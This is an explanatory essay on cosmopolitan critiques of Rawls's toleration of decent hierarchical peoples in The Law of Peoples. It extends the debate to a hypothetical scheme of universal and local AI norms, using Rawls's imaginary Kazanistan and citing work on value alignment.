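# Cosmopolitan critiques of Rawls's toleration of decent hierarchical peoples as a model for AI

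## Rawls's law of peoples and what counts as a decent people

The law of peoples is a theory of international justice by the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), which sets out principles for how whole societies should deal with one another. Its most disputed feature is that liberal democracies should accept some non-liberal societies, which Rawls calls decent, as equals. Rawls (1999) gave the theory its final form in *The Law of Peoples*, six years after a lecture of the same title that had left him dissatisfied. The political philosophers Charles Beitz, Thomas Pogge and Kok-Chor Tan are among its main critics. They think it favours societies at the expense of the individuals in them. Trying to get liberal and non-liberal countries to agree on rules for AI systems raises a similar dispute over which governments get a say and on whose behalf.

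Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is about justice inside a single society. Its central device is the original position, a thought experiment in which representatives choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing facts that would let them favour their own side. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls extends this device to international relations. He asks what foreign policy a reasonably just liberal people should have, not what a just constitution for every country would look like. He takes up the standpoint of non-liberal peoples to check that liberal foreign policy is reasonable from there too, "not to prescribe principles of justice for them" (Introduction and §6.4).

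### Peoples, states and five types of society

In Rawls's theory, a people is a society with its own government, a moral character and what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies". In a liberal people, described in §2.1, the government answers to the voters and serves their fundamental interests, and the moral character is a firm attachment to a conception of right and justice. The sympathies need not come from descent or language. In *Rawls* (2007), Samuel Freeman holds that the only strict requirement is social cooperation under one shared set of basic institutions. He gives the example of the United States, where people of many ethnic, linguistic and religious groups may have little more in common than commitment to one constitution and its history.

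Rawls writes of "peoples" rather than "states" because the word "state" implies two powers that he wants to deny to any government (§2.2). For three centuries after the Thirty Years' War, international law let a state go to war for its own interests and gave it a largely free hand with the population inside its borders. Such a state is rational in the sense that it is good at getting what it wants, which may be territory, glory, converts or an economic lead over its neighbours (§2.3). A people also has interests. It wants to keep its territory, security and institutions, and it wants other peoples to recognise it as an equal, a form of self-respect for which Rawls borrows Rousseau's term *amour-propre* (§3.3). But it pursues these interests on terms that it thinks other peoples could reasonably accept, and it grants them the recognition it asks for itself. Its powers over war and over its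 own members come from the law of peoples, which also limits them.

Rawls sorts domestic societies into five types, in the Introduction and again in §8.1:

- Liberal peoples are reasonably just constitutional democracies.
- Decent peoples are non-liberal but meet certain conditions of right and justice. Nearly everything Rawls writes about them concerns decent hierarchical peoples, which consult their members through groups without treating them as equal citizens. He leaves room for other decent peoples and describes none.
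- Outlaw states refuse to comply with the law of peoples. Most of the ones he discusses are aggressive, but a note to §13.1 puts a peaceful state in the same class if its policy is to violate the human rights of its minorities.
- Burdened societies are not aggressive. They lack the political culture, the skills or the resources that good institutions need.
- Benevolent absolutisms honour human rights but give their members no meaningful role in political decisions.

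Only liberal and decent peoples, which Rawls calls well-ordered, belong to the Society of Peoples, the group of societies that follow the law of peoples in their dealings with one another. A benevolent absolutism is excluded because its ruler consults nobody, even if he respects human rights. Rawls describes such regimes slightly inconsistently, writing in the Introduction that they honour human rights but in §8.1 that they honour "most human rights".

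### The two stages and the eight principles

Rawls arrives at principles by using the original position again, with representatives of peoples instead of citizens. Beitz and Pogge object to this choice. The representatives meet as equals and do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its relative strength, its natural resources or its level of economic development (§3.2).

Liberal peoples go first. Their representatives know that they speak for liberal societies, and they judge proposals by the interests of such societies. In the domestic case the parties had a menu of rival theories to choose from, utilitarianism among them. Here Rawls simply gives them eight principles, taken from the history and usage of international law, and they see no reason to depart from them (§4.4). A utilitarian principle is not even a candidate, since no people would agree in advance to bear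 hardships whenever another people gained more. The parties' real work is to settle how to interpret the eight. In brief, from §4.1:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples respect this.
2. They keep their treaties and undertakings.
3. They are equal, and parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may go to war in self-defence and for no other reason.
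6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on the conduct of war.
8. They assist peoples whose unfavourable conditions stand in the way of a just or decent regime.

Rawls admits in §4.2 that the list is incomplete, and some items have exceptions. In particular, the duty of non-intervention does not always apply to outlaw states and grave violations of human rights.

The second stage includes only representatives of decent hierarchical peoples. Rawls argues in §8.4 that they would adopt the same eight principles, and his argument relies only on the following claims. Decent peoples do not wage aggressive war, so their representatives can accept a starting point that treats all peoples as equals. The representatives want to protect the human rights and the good of their own members, and to keep their security and independence. They also care about the benefits of trade and accept that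 peoples should help one another in time of need.

Rawls justifies a liberal people's internal institutions through an original position among its citizens, but he offers no such argument for the institutions of a decent society, because he regards the domestic original position as a liberal idea that does not apply there. The representatives of liberal and decent peoples deliberate separately and adopt the same eight principles without bargaining with each other. Rawls does think it makes sense to put both kinds of people into a single original position at "another level", when they form regional associations or federations.

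### The criteria of decency

Rawls uses "decency" as a technical term for a standard weaker than reasonableness. He sets out criteria for it in §8.2 but does not define it, and he leaves the reader to judge whether a society that meets them deserves acceptance. He conjectures that most, though not all, reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept it (§8.3).

Rawls first requires that a decent society have no aggressive aims and pursue its ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may have an official comprehensive doctrine, meaning a religious, philosophical or moral view that covers much of life, and this doctrine may shape its government and social policy. If the society seeks wider influence, it must respect the independence of other societies, including their religious and civil liberties. Rawls contrasts such a society with the leading European states during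 the wars of religion.

The remaining criteria concern domestic law, which must secure human rights for all members of the people. A slave society therefore fails. The law must also impose genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory, a condition Rawls adapts from the legal philosopher Philip Soper. Under a system of mere commands, people obey because of the force behind the orders, but in a decent society they can see their legal duties as fitting a shared idea of the common good. They need not think of themselves as free and equal citizens to do so, and may see themselves first as members of a group, with the duties that go with membership.

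Finally, judges and others who administer the law must believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that it is guided by a common good idea of justice, one that takes account of what the society sees as the fundamental interests of everyone in it. A judge who held this belief while the state systematically violated human rights would, even if sincere, be what Rawls calls unreasonable, if not irrational. Officials must also show this belief by being willing to defend the law's demands publicly in court.

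To give members a voice, Rawls also requires a decent hierarchical people to have a consultation hierarchy, a set of representative bodies through which groups are heard before the rulers decide (§9.1). Each person belongs to an estate, a corporation or an association represented by a body in the hierarchy, and there is no rule of one citizen, one vote. In §9.2 Rawls sketches a defence, taken from Hegel, that individual voters tend to focus on their private economic concerns, while people who vote as members of a group consider the broader interests of political life. He presents this as something a decent society might believe, but does not adopt it himself.

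### Kazanistan

Rawls's example in §9.3 is an imaginary Muslim country he names Kazanistan. It does not separate church and state. Islam is the favoured religion, and only Muslims can hold the higher political and judicial offices and influence the government's main decisions, including those on foreign affairs. People of other faiths practise their religions without fear and keep most civic rights. They can serve in the armed forces, even in the senior ranks, which the government hopes will strengthen their loyalty. The rulers have not sought an empire, partly because the country's theologians interpret jihad in a spiritual and moral sense. Rawls compares the rulers' doctrine to one found in Islam some centuries ago and mentions the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians.

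Kazanistan's consultation hierarchy follows six guidelines "quite closely":

1. The rulers consult all groups.
2. Every member of the people belongs to a group.
3. The body that speaks for a group includes at least some people from that group, who know its fundamental interests and share them.
4. The rulers make the final decision. They must weigh the claims of each body they have consulted, and judges and other officials must justify the decision to those who ask.
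5. The decision follows the country's special priorities, one of which is to establish a decent and rational Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. These priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the terms on which each group cooperates are fair and explicit.

Rawls writes under the fourth guideline that consultation "may influence the outcome", but he gives no group a veto. In Kazanistan's assemblies, representatives can raise objections to government policy, and members of the government must reply by explaining how they reconcile the policy with the common good idea of justice. Rawls sets out the rules for these exchanges in §9.1. Members of a group have the right to express dissent at some point in the procedure, often when the group selects its representatives. Officials may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent or unable to understand, because that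 would make the regime paternalistic. Dissenters do not have to accept the reply. They may protest again if they explain why it leaves them dissatisfied, and officials must then give a fuller reply. The only limit is that dissent must stay within the basic framework of the common good idea of justice.

Rawls imagines that dissent in Kazanistan has led to important reforms in the rights and role of women, after the judiciary agreed that existing norms were incompatible with the society's common good idea of justice. In §9.2, he also suggests that where a group such as women has long suffered oppression amounting to a violation of human rights, the victims might fill a majority of the seats on the bodies that represent them.

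In the same section, Rawls allows an established religion to have privileges, and even final authority within the society on some questions, but nobody may persecute another religion or deny its followers the conditions for practising it in peace. Because religious freedom may still be unequal, he calls it essential that a decent hierarchical people allow and help its members to emigrate. He adds that the right to leave should be more than a formality for religious minorities.

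Rawls thinks that a decent hierarchical people like Kazanistan might exist and that such a society is "the best we can realistically—and coherently—hope for". He does not claim that Kazanistan is perfectly just or assume that any actual country is a decent hierarchical people.

### Which human rights

In §8.2, Rawls lists four human rights. The right to life includes the means of subsistence and security. The right to liberty covers freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, along with "a sufficient measure of liberty of conscience" to keep religion and thought free. The third is a right to personal property, and the fourth is formal equality, the rule of natural justice that similar cases should receive similar treatment. Rawls introduces these rights with the word "among", so the list is not quite exhaustive, and in §10.1 he also names the security of ethnic groups from mass murder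 and genocide. There he also makes the limit on conscience explicit, requiring liberty "but not equal liberty".

Human rights have three roles in the theory (§10.2). A society must fulfil them to count as decent. If it does, other peoples have no justification for forceful intervention, which for Rawls includes diplomatic and economic sanctions as well as military force. Human rights also limit how far peoples may differ from one another and remain in good standing.

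How much the list leaves out is clearest from note 23 to §10.2, where Rawls sorts the articles of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948). Articles 3 to 18 can all pass as "human rights proper", subject to some questions of interpretation. To these he adds what follows from them, such as the rights behind the conventions on genocide and apartheid. Article 1, on the freedom and equal dignity of all human beings, he describes as closer to a liberal aspiration. Articles 22 and 23, which include social security and equal pay for equal work, seem to him to presuppose particular kinds of institutions. He does not discuss Articles 19 to 21, and these are the political ones:

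- Article 19 is freedom of opinion and expression, including the freedom to seek and pass on information across frontiers.
- Article 20 is freedom of peaceful assembly and association, with a ban on compelling anyone to belong to an association.
- Article 21 is the right to take part in government, directly or through freely chosen representatives. It includes equal access to public service and regular, genuine elections by universal and equal suffrage.

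Kazanistan would clearly violate Article 21, because it reserves its high offices for Muslims. The guideline that every member must belong to a group also seems to conflict with Article 20, at least if the group is one a person could otherwise decline to join.

The sixteen articles that Rawls approves go well beyond the four headings in §8.2. In the text the United Nations adopted, they include a fair and public hearing, the presumption of innocence, privacy, asylum from persecution, nationality and marriage by free consent. Some are hard to fit to the society Rawls describes. Article 18 covers the freedom to change one's religion and to manifest it in public, and Article 7 promises everyone the equal protection of the law without discrimination, while decent peoples have to provide only a sufficient and possibly unequal liberty of conscience. Reconciling them depends heavily on the proviso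 about interpretation. It is probably safer to read §8.2 as stating the requirement and the note as giving a rough idea of its reach.

### Toleration as recognition

In §7.1, Rawls uses "toleration" to mean more than leaving others alone. Liberal peoples must refrain from military, economic and diplomatic sanctions against decent peoples, and must also recognise them as equal members in good standing of the Society of Peoples, with the rights and obligations of membership. One obligation is a duty of civility, which requires a people to give the others reasons for its actions in terms that different peoples can share, rather than in the terms of its own comprehensive doctrine.

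The benevolent absolutism shows that one demand can apply without the other. As long as it honours human rights, nobody may forcibly intervene in it, and Rawls grants it a right to defend itself against attack (§13.2). But it is not a member of the Society of Peoples, and liberal peoples do not accept it as an equal, whereas a decent people is entitled to both non-intervention and acceptance as an equal.

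Recognising a people as decent even limits how liberal governments may encourage it to become more liberal. In §11.3 Rawls advises against one people subsidising another as a reward for becoming more liberal, and he thinks an ideal United Nations should not offer its members such incentives either. Private citizens may raise money for the purpose, and a decent people may ask for a loan to reform itself. Anyone may still criticise a decent people (§11.2). Rawls writes that a decent hierarchical society does not treat its own members justly as free and equal citizens, and Freeman stresses that nothing in the book withdraws Rawls's earlier view that every society has a duty to become just in the liberal sense. Rawls recognises decent peoples all the same, mainly because mutual respect among peoples is important.

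Rawls's cosmopolitan critics hold that individual persons, wherever they live, are the ultimate units of moral concern. Beitz, Pogge and Tan hold a liberal form of this view. Freeman, who defends Rawls against it, reports that its proponents combine the ideas that all persons have equal moral status and that social arrangements must be justifiable to everyone in the world. They infer that all persons should have the same basic rights and liberties, and that some egalitarian principle of distribution should apply globally. A cosmopolitan need not want a world state, but will regard national borders as morally secondary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* explains that liberals refuse to let luck decide how institutions treat a person, and that nobody chooses a country of birth any more than a race or a gender. The cosmopolitan counterpart to Rawls's procedure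 is a global original position, in which the parties represent all the world's individuals rather than peoples. Rawls says in §11.1 that these parties would adopt as their first principle that all persons have equal basic rights and liberties. Kazanistan's rule on high office would violate that principle.

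## What the same scheme would mean for AI norms

*The Law of Peoples* does not discuss AI. The closest link is Iason Gabriel's work on alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asks in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) whose values those should be. He doubts that the answer is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found it could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so an AI system that followed it would impose one group's values on the rest. Gabriel takes this point from Rawls, along with the idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people who disagree about religion or philosophy accept the same principles for a particular subject, each for their own reasons.

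### Gabriel's case for global principles

Gabriel first considers aligning an AI system with the principles of justice of the society that uses it, so long as those principles have the right kind of support there. He cites *The Law of Peoples* for the view that non-liberal societies can have their own overlapping consensus. He writes that people in both liberal and non-liberal societies would then live under principles they have endorsed, which largely avoids the problem of imposing values.

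For a decent hierarchical people, this seems too optimistic. Rawls holds that such a people's idea of justice is part of a comprehensive doctrine (§8.2), whereas an overlapping consensus is supposed to form around principles that don't depend on any such doctrine. He also expects less than endorsement from Kazanistan's religious minorities, conjecturing in §9.3 that they will be "less wedded" than Muslims to some of the country's special priorities but will still regard them as significant. An AI system that followed Kazanistan's official idea of the common good would therefore impose something on these minorities, even if Kazanistan met every criterion of decency.

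Gabriel himself thinks that domestic principles are not enough, and he gives three reasons for seeking global ones:

- Ideas of justice vary between societies, and some allow practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life. Governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. It may be necessary to build in constraints even against practices with wide local support.
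- Societies whose principles do no harm at home can still clash with each other. Gabriel borrows from the psychologist Joshua Greene the observation that decent, morally motivated people often come into conflict because their commonsense views of right and wrong differ.
- Advanced AI may be a global technology that nobody can easily divide up by country. Governments and providers have changed how the Internet works in different places, but its basic design and protocols still matter everywhere.

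The point about oppressive practices fits easily into a Rawlsian scheme, because human rights already limit what a people may do to its members. The comparison with the Internet is harder to fit. If an AI system gets most of its character from training that all countries share, controlling its behaviour in one country achieves less than it seems to. This worry may have weakened since 2020. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model could switch between differently weighted sets of values when a user selects a mode or writes a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. A government could presumably demand a set weighted for its own country.

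Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is the doctrine of human rights. He notes that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought all contain justifications for it, and that it may cover health care and education as well as protection from violence. Rawls's shorter list includes neither health care nor education, but he also thinks people can reach human rights from different starting points (§8.3). A liberal can see them as a subset of the rights of equal citizens, and a member of a decent society can see them as conditions for any social cooperation. Herr (2022), in *Overlapping Consensus View of Human Rights*, develops this idea, arguing that human rights are a module that fits into every acceptable comprehensive doctrine, including those of decent peoples. Herr presents the view as a reconstruction from clues in Rawls's book, so it is probably best not to treat it as Rawls's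 stated position.

Gabriel admits that using human rights in this way has difficulties. Negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support, but they only rule out certain actions and give an AI system little guidance on what else to do. Positive rights to goods and services would give it more guidance, but have less support around the world. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe to individuals, so it is unclear what they imply for a machine's behaviour. Gabriel also draws on the philosopher Henry Shue, who sees human rights as guarantees against "standard threats", to suggest that people may need new rights if digital technology creates new threats of this kind. A list from 1999 would then be out of date.

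Gabriel also looks for agreement in existing codes of AI ethics. He cites Anna Jobin and colleagues, who surveyed 84 documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these principles mean and how to implement them. Private companies had produced the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

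His other two proposals are a veil of ignorance and democratic procedures. The parties behind his veil are individuals who do not know who they are or what they believe. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might insist that it work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off people in the world. This setup is much closer to a global original position than to Rawls's meeting of peoples. Gabriel also asks whether voting should represent individuals or states, the question that divides Rawls from his cosmopolitan critics, but he leaves it open.

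### Political approaches to alignment since 2020

Later work has focused more on how to choose principles than on a global list of them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which Gabriel co-wrote, still treats a global overlapping consensus as an aspiration if AI comes to have global reach, but it also says that people profoundly affected by a technology have a right to contribute to the discussion. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) go further and argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles fair processes produce. They reject two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give incomplete guidance and fail to take seriously the need to justify an AI system's conduct to the people it influences.

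Gabriel and Keeling expect fair processes to produce principles that are sensitive to context. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report with Gabriel as lead author, also allows principles to vary somewhat with local customs, which leaves room for countries to differ. However, the report's model of a fair process is democratic deliberation, and Kazanistan's consultation of groups probably would not qualify.

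This work is usually concerned with individuals. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel applies egalitarian norms of justice to AI within a society. These norms require AI systems to support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) also places individuals behind Rawls's veil. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin recommend impartial deliberation as a way to identify principles.

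Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose many AI systems, with standards that depend on each system's social role rather than on the country. All relevant stakeholders would negotiate these standards. A tutor and a medical assistant might then follow different norms in the same city. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time, because an AI system that serves its operator perfectly can still do harm if the operator's goals are bad. They do not want to impose a single vision of human flourishing, and Rawls would agree. But their project would open a people's institutions to revision, while Rawls only asks whether those institutions are decent.

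A decent people would have particular trouble meeting the conditions that Schuster and Kilov (2025) propose for morally controversial decisions by AI in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. They base these conditions on the case of unelected officials, whose decisions people have good reason to accept if there is indirect democratic oversight and the officials can give reasonable justifications that others can contest. Kazanistan's officials must answer objections, so its AI systems might meet the condition about justification, but they would still lack democratic oversight.

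Two papers from 2026 address problems close to Rawls's without using his solution. *Justice After Identity* treats alignment as a matter of justified governance, which needs a procedure for telling legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. Rawls tried to draw that line for whole societies with his criteria of decency. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, which uses Rawls's later work on pluralism, argues that an AI system should keep disagreements about values visible in a conversation rather than simply agree with the user. Decent peoples seem to play no part in this later literature, and Gabriel's 2020 remark about non-liberal societies may be the closest that writing on alignment has come to discussing them.

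### Two kinds of say

No published scheme of this kind seems to exist, so the one below is an extrapolation from Rawls. In this Rawlsian AI scheme, liberal and decent peoples agree as equals on universal AI norms, which are rules on AI behaviour that hold in every society. Each people then sets local AI norms for its own territory, within the limits of the universal ones.

A decent people would have a say over both local and universal norms, but the two powers affect different individuals. Suppose Kazanistan adopts a local norm against satire of the official religion. Assistants in Kazanistan stop writing it, and users in Norway are unaffected. If Kazanistan instead persuades other peoples to make the prohibition universal, assistants in Norway have to stop too. Kazanistan could also use its equal voice to block a universal norm allowing religious satire. Norway could still allow it locally,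 but people in other decent societies would lose a guarantee they might have had.

A benevolent absolutism, which Rawls shields from intervention but does not accept as an equal, would presumably control its local AI norms but have no part in writing the universal ones. So a reason to leave a government alone is not automatically a reason to give it influence over everyone else. The philosopher Catherine Audard quotes Rawls's remark that how peoples treat each other and how they treat their own members are "two different things", and observes that most thinkers see a deep connection between them. The two are hard to separate in universal AI norms, which would be an agreement between peoples about what AI systems may do for individuals.

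The meaning of an equal voice is also less clear for AI. Rawls's representatives only have to interpret principles already familiar from international law. The disagreements that Jobin and colleagues found suggest that AI has no comparable stock of settled principles, so peoples would have to choose the norms as well as interpret them. They would probably also need a permanent organisation to revise the norms as the technology changed. The nearest thing in Rawls is a federation of liberal and decent peoples, but he gives no voting rule for it, and much would depend on whether each people had a veto.

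The table gives the rest of the scheme. Its right-hand column applies Rawls's ideas to AI and does not come from his text.

| Element | In Rawls's theory | In the Rawlsian AI scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Representatives of liberal and decent peoples, who are equals whatever the size of their people | Representatives of the same peoples choose universal AI norms. Individuals and AI developers are not parties. |
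| Human rights list | A condition of good standing and a limit on how far peoples may differ | A minimum for local AI norms. No people may use them to violate a right on the list. |
| Non-intervention | No military, economic or diplomatic sanctions against a decent people | No government uses sanctions to change another people's local AI norms if these respect the minimum. |
| Consultation | Rulers hear every group before they decide, and officials answer dissent | Rulers hear every group before they set local AI norms or take a position on universal ones, and officials give reasons for the result. |

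Rawls does not explain how Kazanistan can consult every group on foreign affairs when only Muslims may influence its main decisions. A position on universal AI norms is part of foreign affairs, so a non-Muslim group could perhaps state its view but have no influence on how Kazanistan used its equal voice.

### An assistant in Kazanistan

Suppose, in an example not taken from Rawls or Gabriel, that a company offers a general-purpose AI assistant in Kazanistan. The universal norms require only that local norms respect the human rights on Rawls's list. After consulting the groups, the rulers order the assistant to refuse certain requests. Because the state ordered the refusals, one can ask whether it is violating the user's rights. This avoids some of Gabriel's difficulty about applying human rights to machines.

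Rawls invented Kazanistan, so it is not evidence of how any Muslim country would govern AI. In *The Kazanistan Papers*, Murad Idris uses Rawls's archives to trace how he did so, contributing to critical work on how Euro-American thinkers construct Islam. The same requests could come up under any official religion.

The first user is a non-Muslim who asks how to challenge the rule that bars her from high office. Rawls's list permits the rule, since liberty of conscience need not be equal (§8.2, note 2), and it contains no right to dissent. If the list were the only constraint, the government could require the assistant to state the law and refuse any further help. The consultation hierarchy protects her by giving her a right to express dissent at some point in the procedure. An assistant that helped her put an objection to her group's representatives would be helping her use that right. A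 ban on such help would be hard to reconcile with the officials' duty to take dissent seriously, although Rawls does not say that people must be free to get help expressing it.

It is less certain which arguments the assistant could give her, because dissent has to stay within the basic framework of the common good idea of justice. She might argue that the exclusion conflicts with Kazanistan's own commitment to respect its minorities. In Rawls's story, a similar argument improved women's rights, and the government would have little ground for blocking this one. She might argue instead that every office should be open to all citizens because they are equal. That argument relies on a liberal idea that Kazanistan does not accept, and the government could plausibly make the assistant refuse to develop it. Rawls does not say whether the exclusion is itself part of the basic framework. If it is,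 even the first, more cautious argument might be forbidden.

Another woman wants to petition the government directly because she thinks the official body for her group ignores people like her. The government has much more freedom in this case, because Rawls's list omits freedom of expression, assembly and association, and he has people express dissent as members of their groups. The list would let the government make the assistant refuse to help her draft the petition or collect signatures, and the assistant could refer her back to the body she is complaining about.

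Her case is stronger if the petition concerns a violation of human rights, such as forced labour. Rawls requires a consultation procedure that stops all such violations (§9.2), so the procedure has failed if her group's body ignores one. But he does not describe another route for her, or say whether a person can belong to several groups or move between them, which might give her a second chance to be heard. In note 16 he concedes that full democratic and liberal rights may in fact be necessary to prevent violations of human rights. He leaves this open because he is asking only whether we can imagine a decent society without those rights and whether we should tolerate it. If those democratic and liberal rights are necessary, a ban on independent petitions endangers the human rights on the list even when a particular petition is about something else.

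The third user is a Muslim who asks for the best arguments for leaving Islam. Rawls's list includes freedom of religion, and he accepts Article 18 of the *Universal Declaration*, so the government could not punish the user for leaving. Presumably it also could not make the assistant report the question to the police, since people would then be afraid to ask. Kazanistan's rulers believe that only God may punish wrong belief (§9.3, note 17), but Rawls does not require other peoples to hold this doctrine to count as decent.

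Withholding the arguments is milder than punishment, and Rawls's text does not settle whether it is allowed. Although one could say that freedom of thought means little to a believer who may not hear the other side, the right to seek information comes from Article 19, which Rawls does not discuss, and he allows religious liberty to be unequal. The government might therefore let the assistant give a Christian reasons to convert to Islam but make it refuse to give a Muslim reasons to convert to Christianity. Rawls's discussion of religious freedom in Kazanistan is mostly about long-established minorities who want to practise their faith in peace, and he does not mention Muslims who want to leave theirs. A refusal would clearly fail the standard of *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, that disagreements about values should stay visible, but that standard is much more demanding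 than Rawls's list.

Much probably depends on what else the user can read. The refusal is an inconvenience if he can find the same arguments in a library. But if most people look things up through an assistant and few other sources remain, it could leave him without a sufficient measure of freedom of thought. His right to emigrate is clearer, so the government could not make the assistant refuse to explain how to leave the country.

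Liberal peoples might try to settle the user's case with a universal norm that assistants must present the arguments for and against any religion on request. Kazanistan's government, which the user had no vote in choosing, would have an equal voice in deciding on the norm and could oppose it.

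## The case for tolerating decent peoples

Kazanistan's government would have this equal voice even though it does not treat its own members as equals. Rawls gives most of his reasons for accepting this in §7 and adds others in §§8.4 and 11. Some are reasons not to impose sanctions on a decent people, and some are reasons to recognise it as an equal. He often treats the two kinds together, but the distinction matters because a benevolent absolutism is exempt from sanctions yet excluded from the Society of Peoples.

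### Why being non-liberal is not enough for sanctions

Rawls begins with an opponent's argument (§7.2). Citizens of a liberal society disagree about which liberal conception of justice is best, but they all think that non-liberal societies fail to treat people as truly free and equal. The opponent concludes that such societies are always open to some kind of sanction and that liberal foreign policy should gradually make every society liberal. Rawls accepts the premise about unequal treatment but rejects the inference, which also requires the premise that this kind of injustice always justifies sanctions. Nobody can know whether that is true before working out a theory of how peoples should treat each other, so assuming it at the start begs the question.

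Rawls also objects in §11.1 that the global original position assumes what it was supposed to show. Its parties would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, which makes every non-liberal society unacceptable from the start. A cosmopolitan can fairly reply that a meeting of peoples has its own built-in assumption, that a government may speak for members it treats unequally. Given that reply, Rawls's argument establishes only that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to impose sanctions on a decent people, who must explain why its particular injustices call for that response.

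Liberal peoples don't sanction each other for every injustice they see. Rawls mentions that some are far more egalitarian than others (§11.2). *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, by the political theorist Stephen Macedo (2004), gives more examples. The United Kingdom has a monarch and an established religion. Germany bans anti-constitutional parties that the United States would protect, and Europeans are shocked that Americans keep the death penalty and do not guarantee everyone basic health insurance. All of these countries give their citizens an equal vote, so they differ much less from each other than from Kazanistan. But these examples show that a liberal can think a society unjust in some important way and still accept it.

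It also matters who would impose the sanctions. Rawls warns of error, miscalculation and arrogance, but insists that these dangers are not the whole case for toleration. In §5.4, on why democracies sometimes fail to keep the peace, he lists elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran that the United States overturned, and blames monopolistic and oligarchic interests that used national security as a cover. He doesn't connect this list with toleration, but a rule that non-liberal societies are always proper targets for sanctions would give such interests another excuse.

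All of this is about sanctions. Someone could accept it all and still think that Kazanistan should not be an equal member of the Society of Peoples.

### Respect and resentment

Rawls argues for recognizing decent peoples mainly because peoples need one another's respect. If liberal peoples insist that all peoples be liberal, they deny decent peoples the respect they are due (§7.3). This may wound the self-respect of a decent people and of its individual members, and cause great bitterness. Rawls therefore thinks that denying respect requires strong reasons. A liberal people can't claim that a decent people violates human rights, refuses to consult its members or forbids dissent, because a decent people does none of these things. In §17.2 he adds that mutual respect is part of the basic structure and political climate of the Society of Peoples, so contempt between two members damages something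 they all share.

Rawls must mean here that a decent people would be justified in resenting exclusion, not just that it would resent it. He writes of "due respect" and of a "proper" pride. The rulers of outlaw states also resent being shut out, and nobody thinks this earns them a place. The argument then depends on whether meeting the criteria of decency is enough to deserve recognition. Cosmopolitans will say it isn't, and the fact that peoples care about respect does not settle the disagreement.

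It is also unclear which individuals would feel insulted. Macedo notes that some people in less developed societies, especially former colonies, keenly resent "Westernization", and many Muslims in Kazanistan might well take an insult to their country personally. The non-Muslim woman who cannot hold high office might be glad to hear that foreign governments refuse to accept the rule. But Macedo, drawing on work by Susan Okin and Monique Deveaux, writes that women in traditional but modernising cultures often seem to want gradual change that lets them keep their place in the community, and may not be eager for outside intervention if they have adequate opportunities to speak. People can dislike intervention, though, and still welcome support from abroad.

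Interpreters of Rawls disagree about how much criticism of decent peoples is compatible with respecting them. Macedo thinks Rawls rules out even official criticism. Samuel Freeman, in his book *Rawls*, leaves private citizens free to criticise and boycott a decent people but counts hostile criticism by a government as a form of interference. Rawls is more permissive in §11.2, where he says that liberal peoples have a right to raise critical objections and that doing so is fully consistent with the liberties of decent peoples. On that view, Norway could publicly tell Kazanistan that its rule on high office is unjust and still treat it as an equal.

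### Belonging and self-government

Rawls gives another reason in §7.3, based on the good of individuals. He claims that, other things being equal, it is good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public and civic life. He infers that peoples should have significant room for self-determination, and that the Society of Peoples should have a loose or confederative form. He also believes that some cultures and ways of life are good in themselves, but he leaves that question aside in this argument.

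Cosmopolitans can accept the premise, since it is about what is good for persons, but point out that other things are not equal in Kazanistan. A member who may take part in civic life but not in the government's main decisions has less of this good than her neighbours. The culture doesn't obviously need the exclusion either, since Muslims there would still have their religion, their history and their public life if Kazanistan opened its high offices to everyone. Rawls could answer that foreigners would do harm by forcing the change on Kazanistan. That seems right, but again it is an objection only to coercion.

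Macedo thinks that a defence of toleration should not start from cultural diversity. In his view, the mere fact that societies disagree has no moral weight, and principles of justice that bend to it depend on whatever people happen to believe. Starting from diversity also helps authoritarian rulers who claim to speak for their culture. His example is Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, who argued that Asian societies put family and community ahead of freedom of expression. Macedo quotes the political scientist Jack Donnelly's reply that if Asians really have these values, one can trust them to use the usual human rights in a way that reflects them.

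Macedo argues that collective self-government is what deserves respect. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum had asked why a group should get special treatment once it manages to form a state. Macedo answers that a self-governing people makes the laws of property and family life, taxes and punishes its members, may draft them to fight, and takes joint responsibility for their health and welfare. Borders are often historical accidents, but they come to matter because they mark how far this responsibility extends. Americans, for example, feel responsible for what happens in Mississippi in a way that they don't for Ontario. On this view, a self-governing people is entitled to make its own mistakes.

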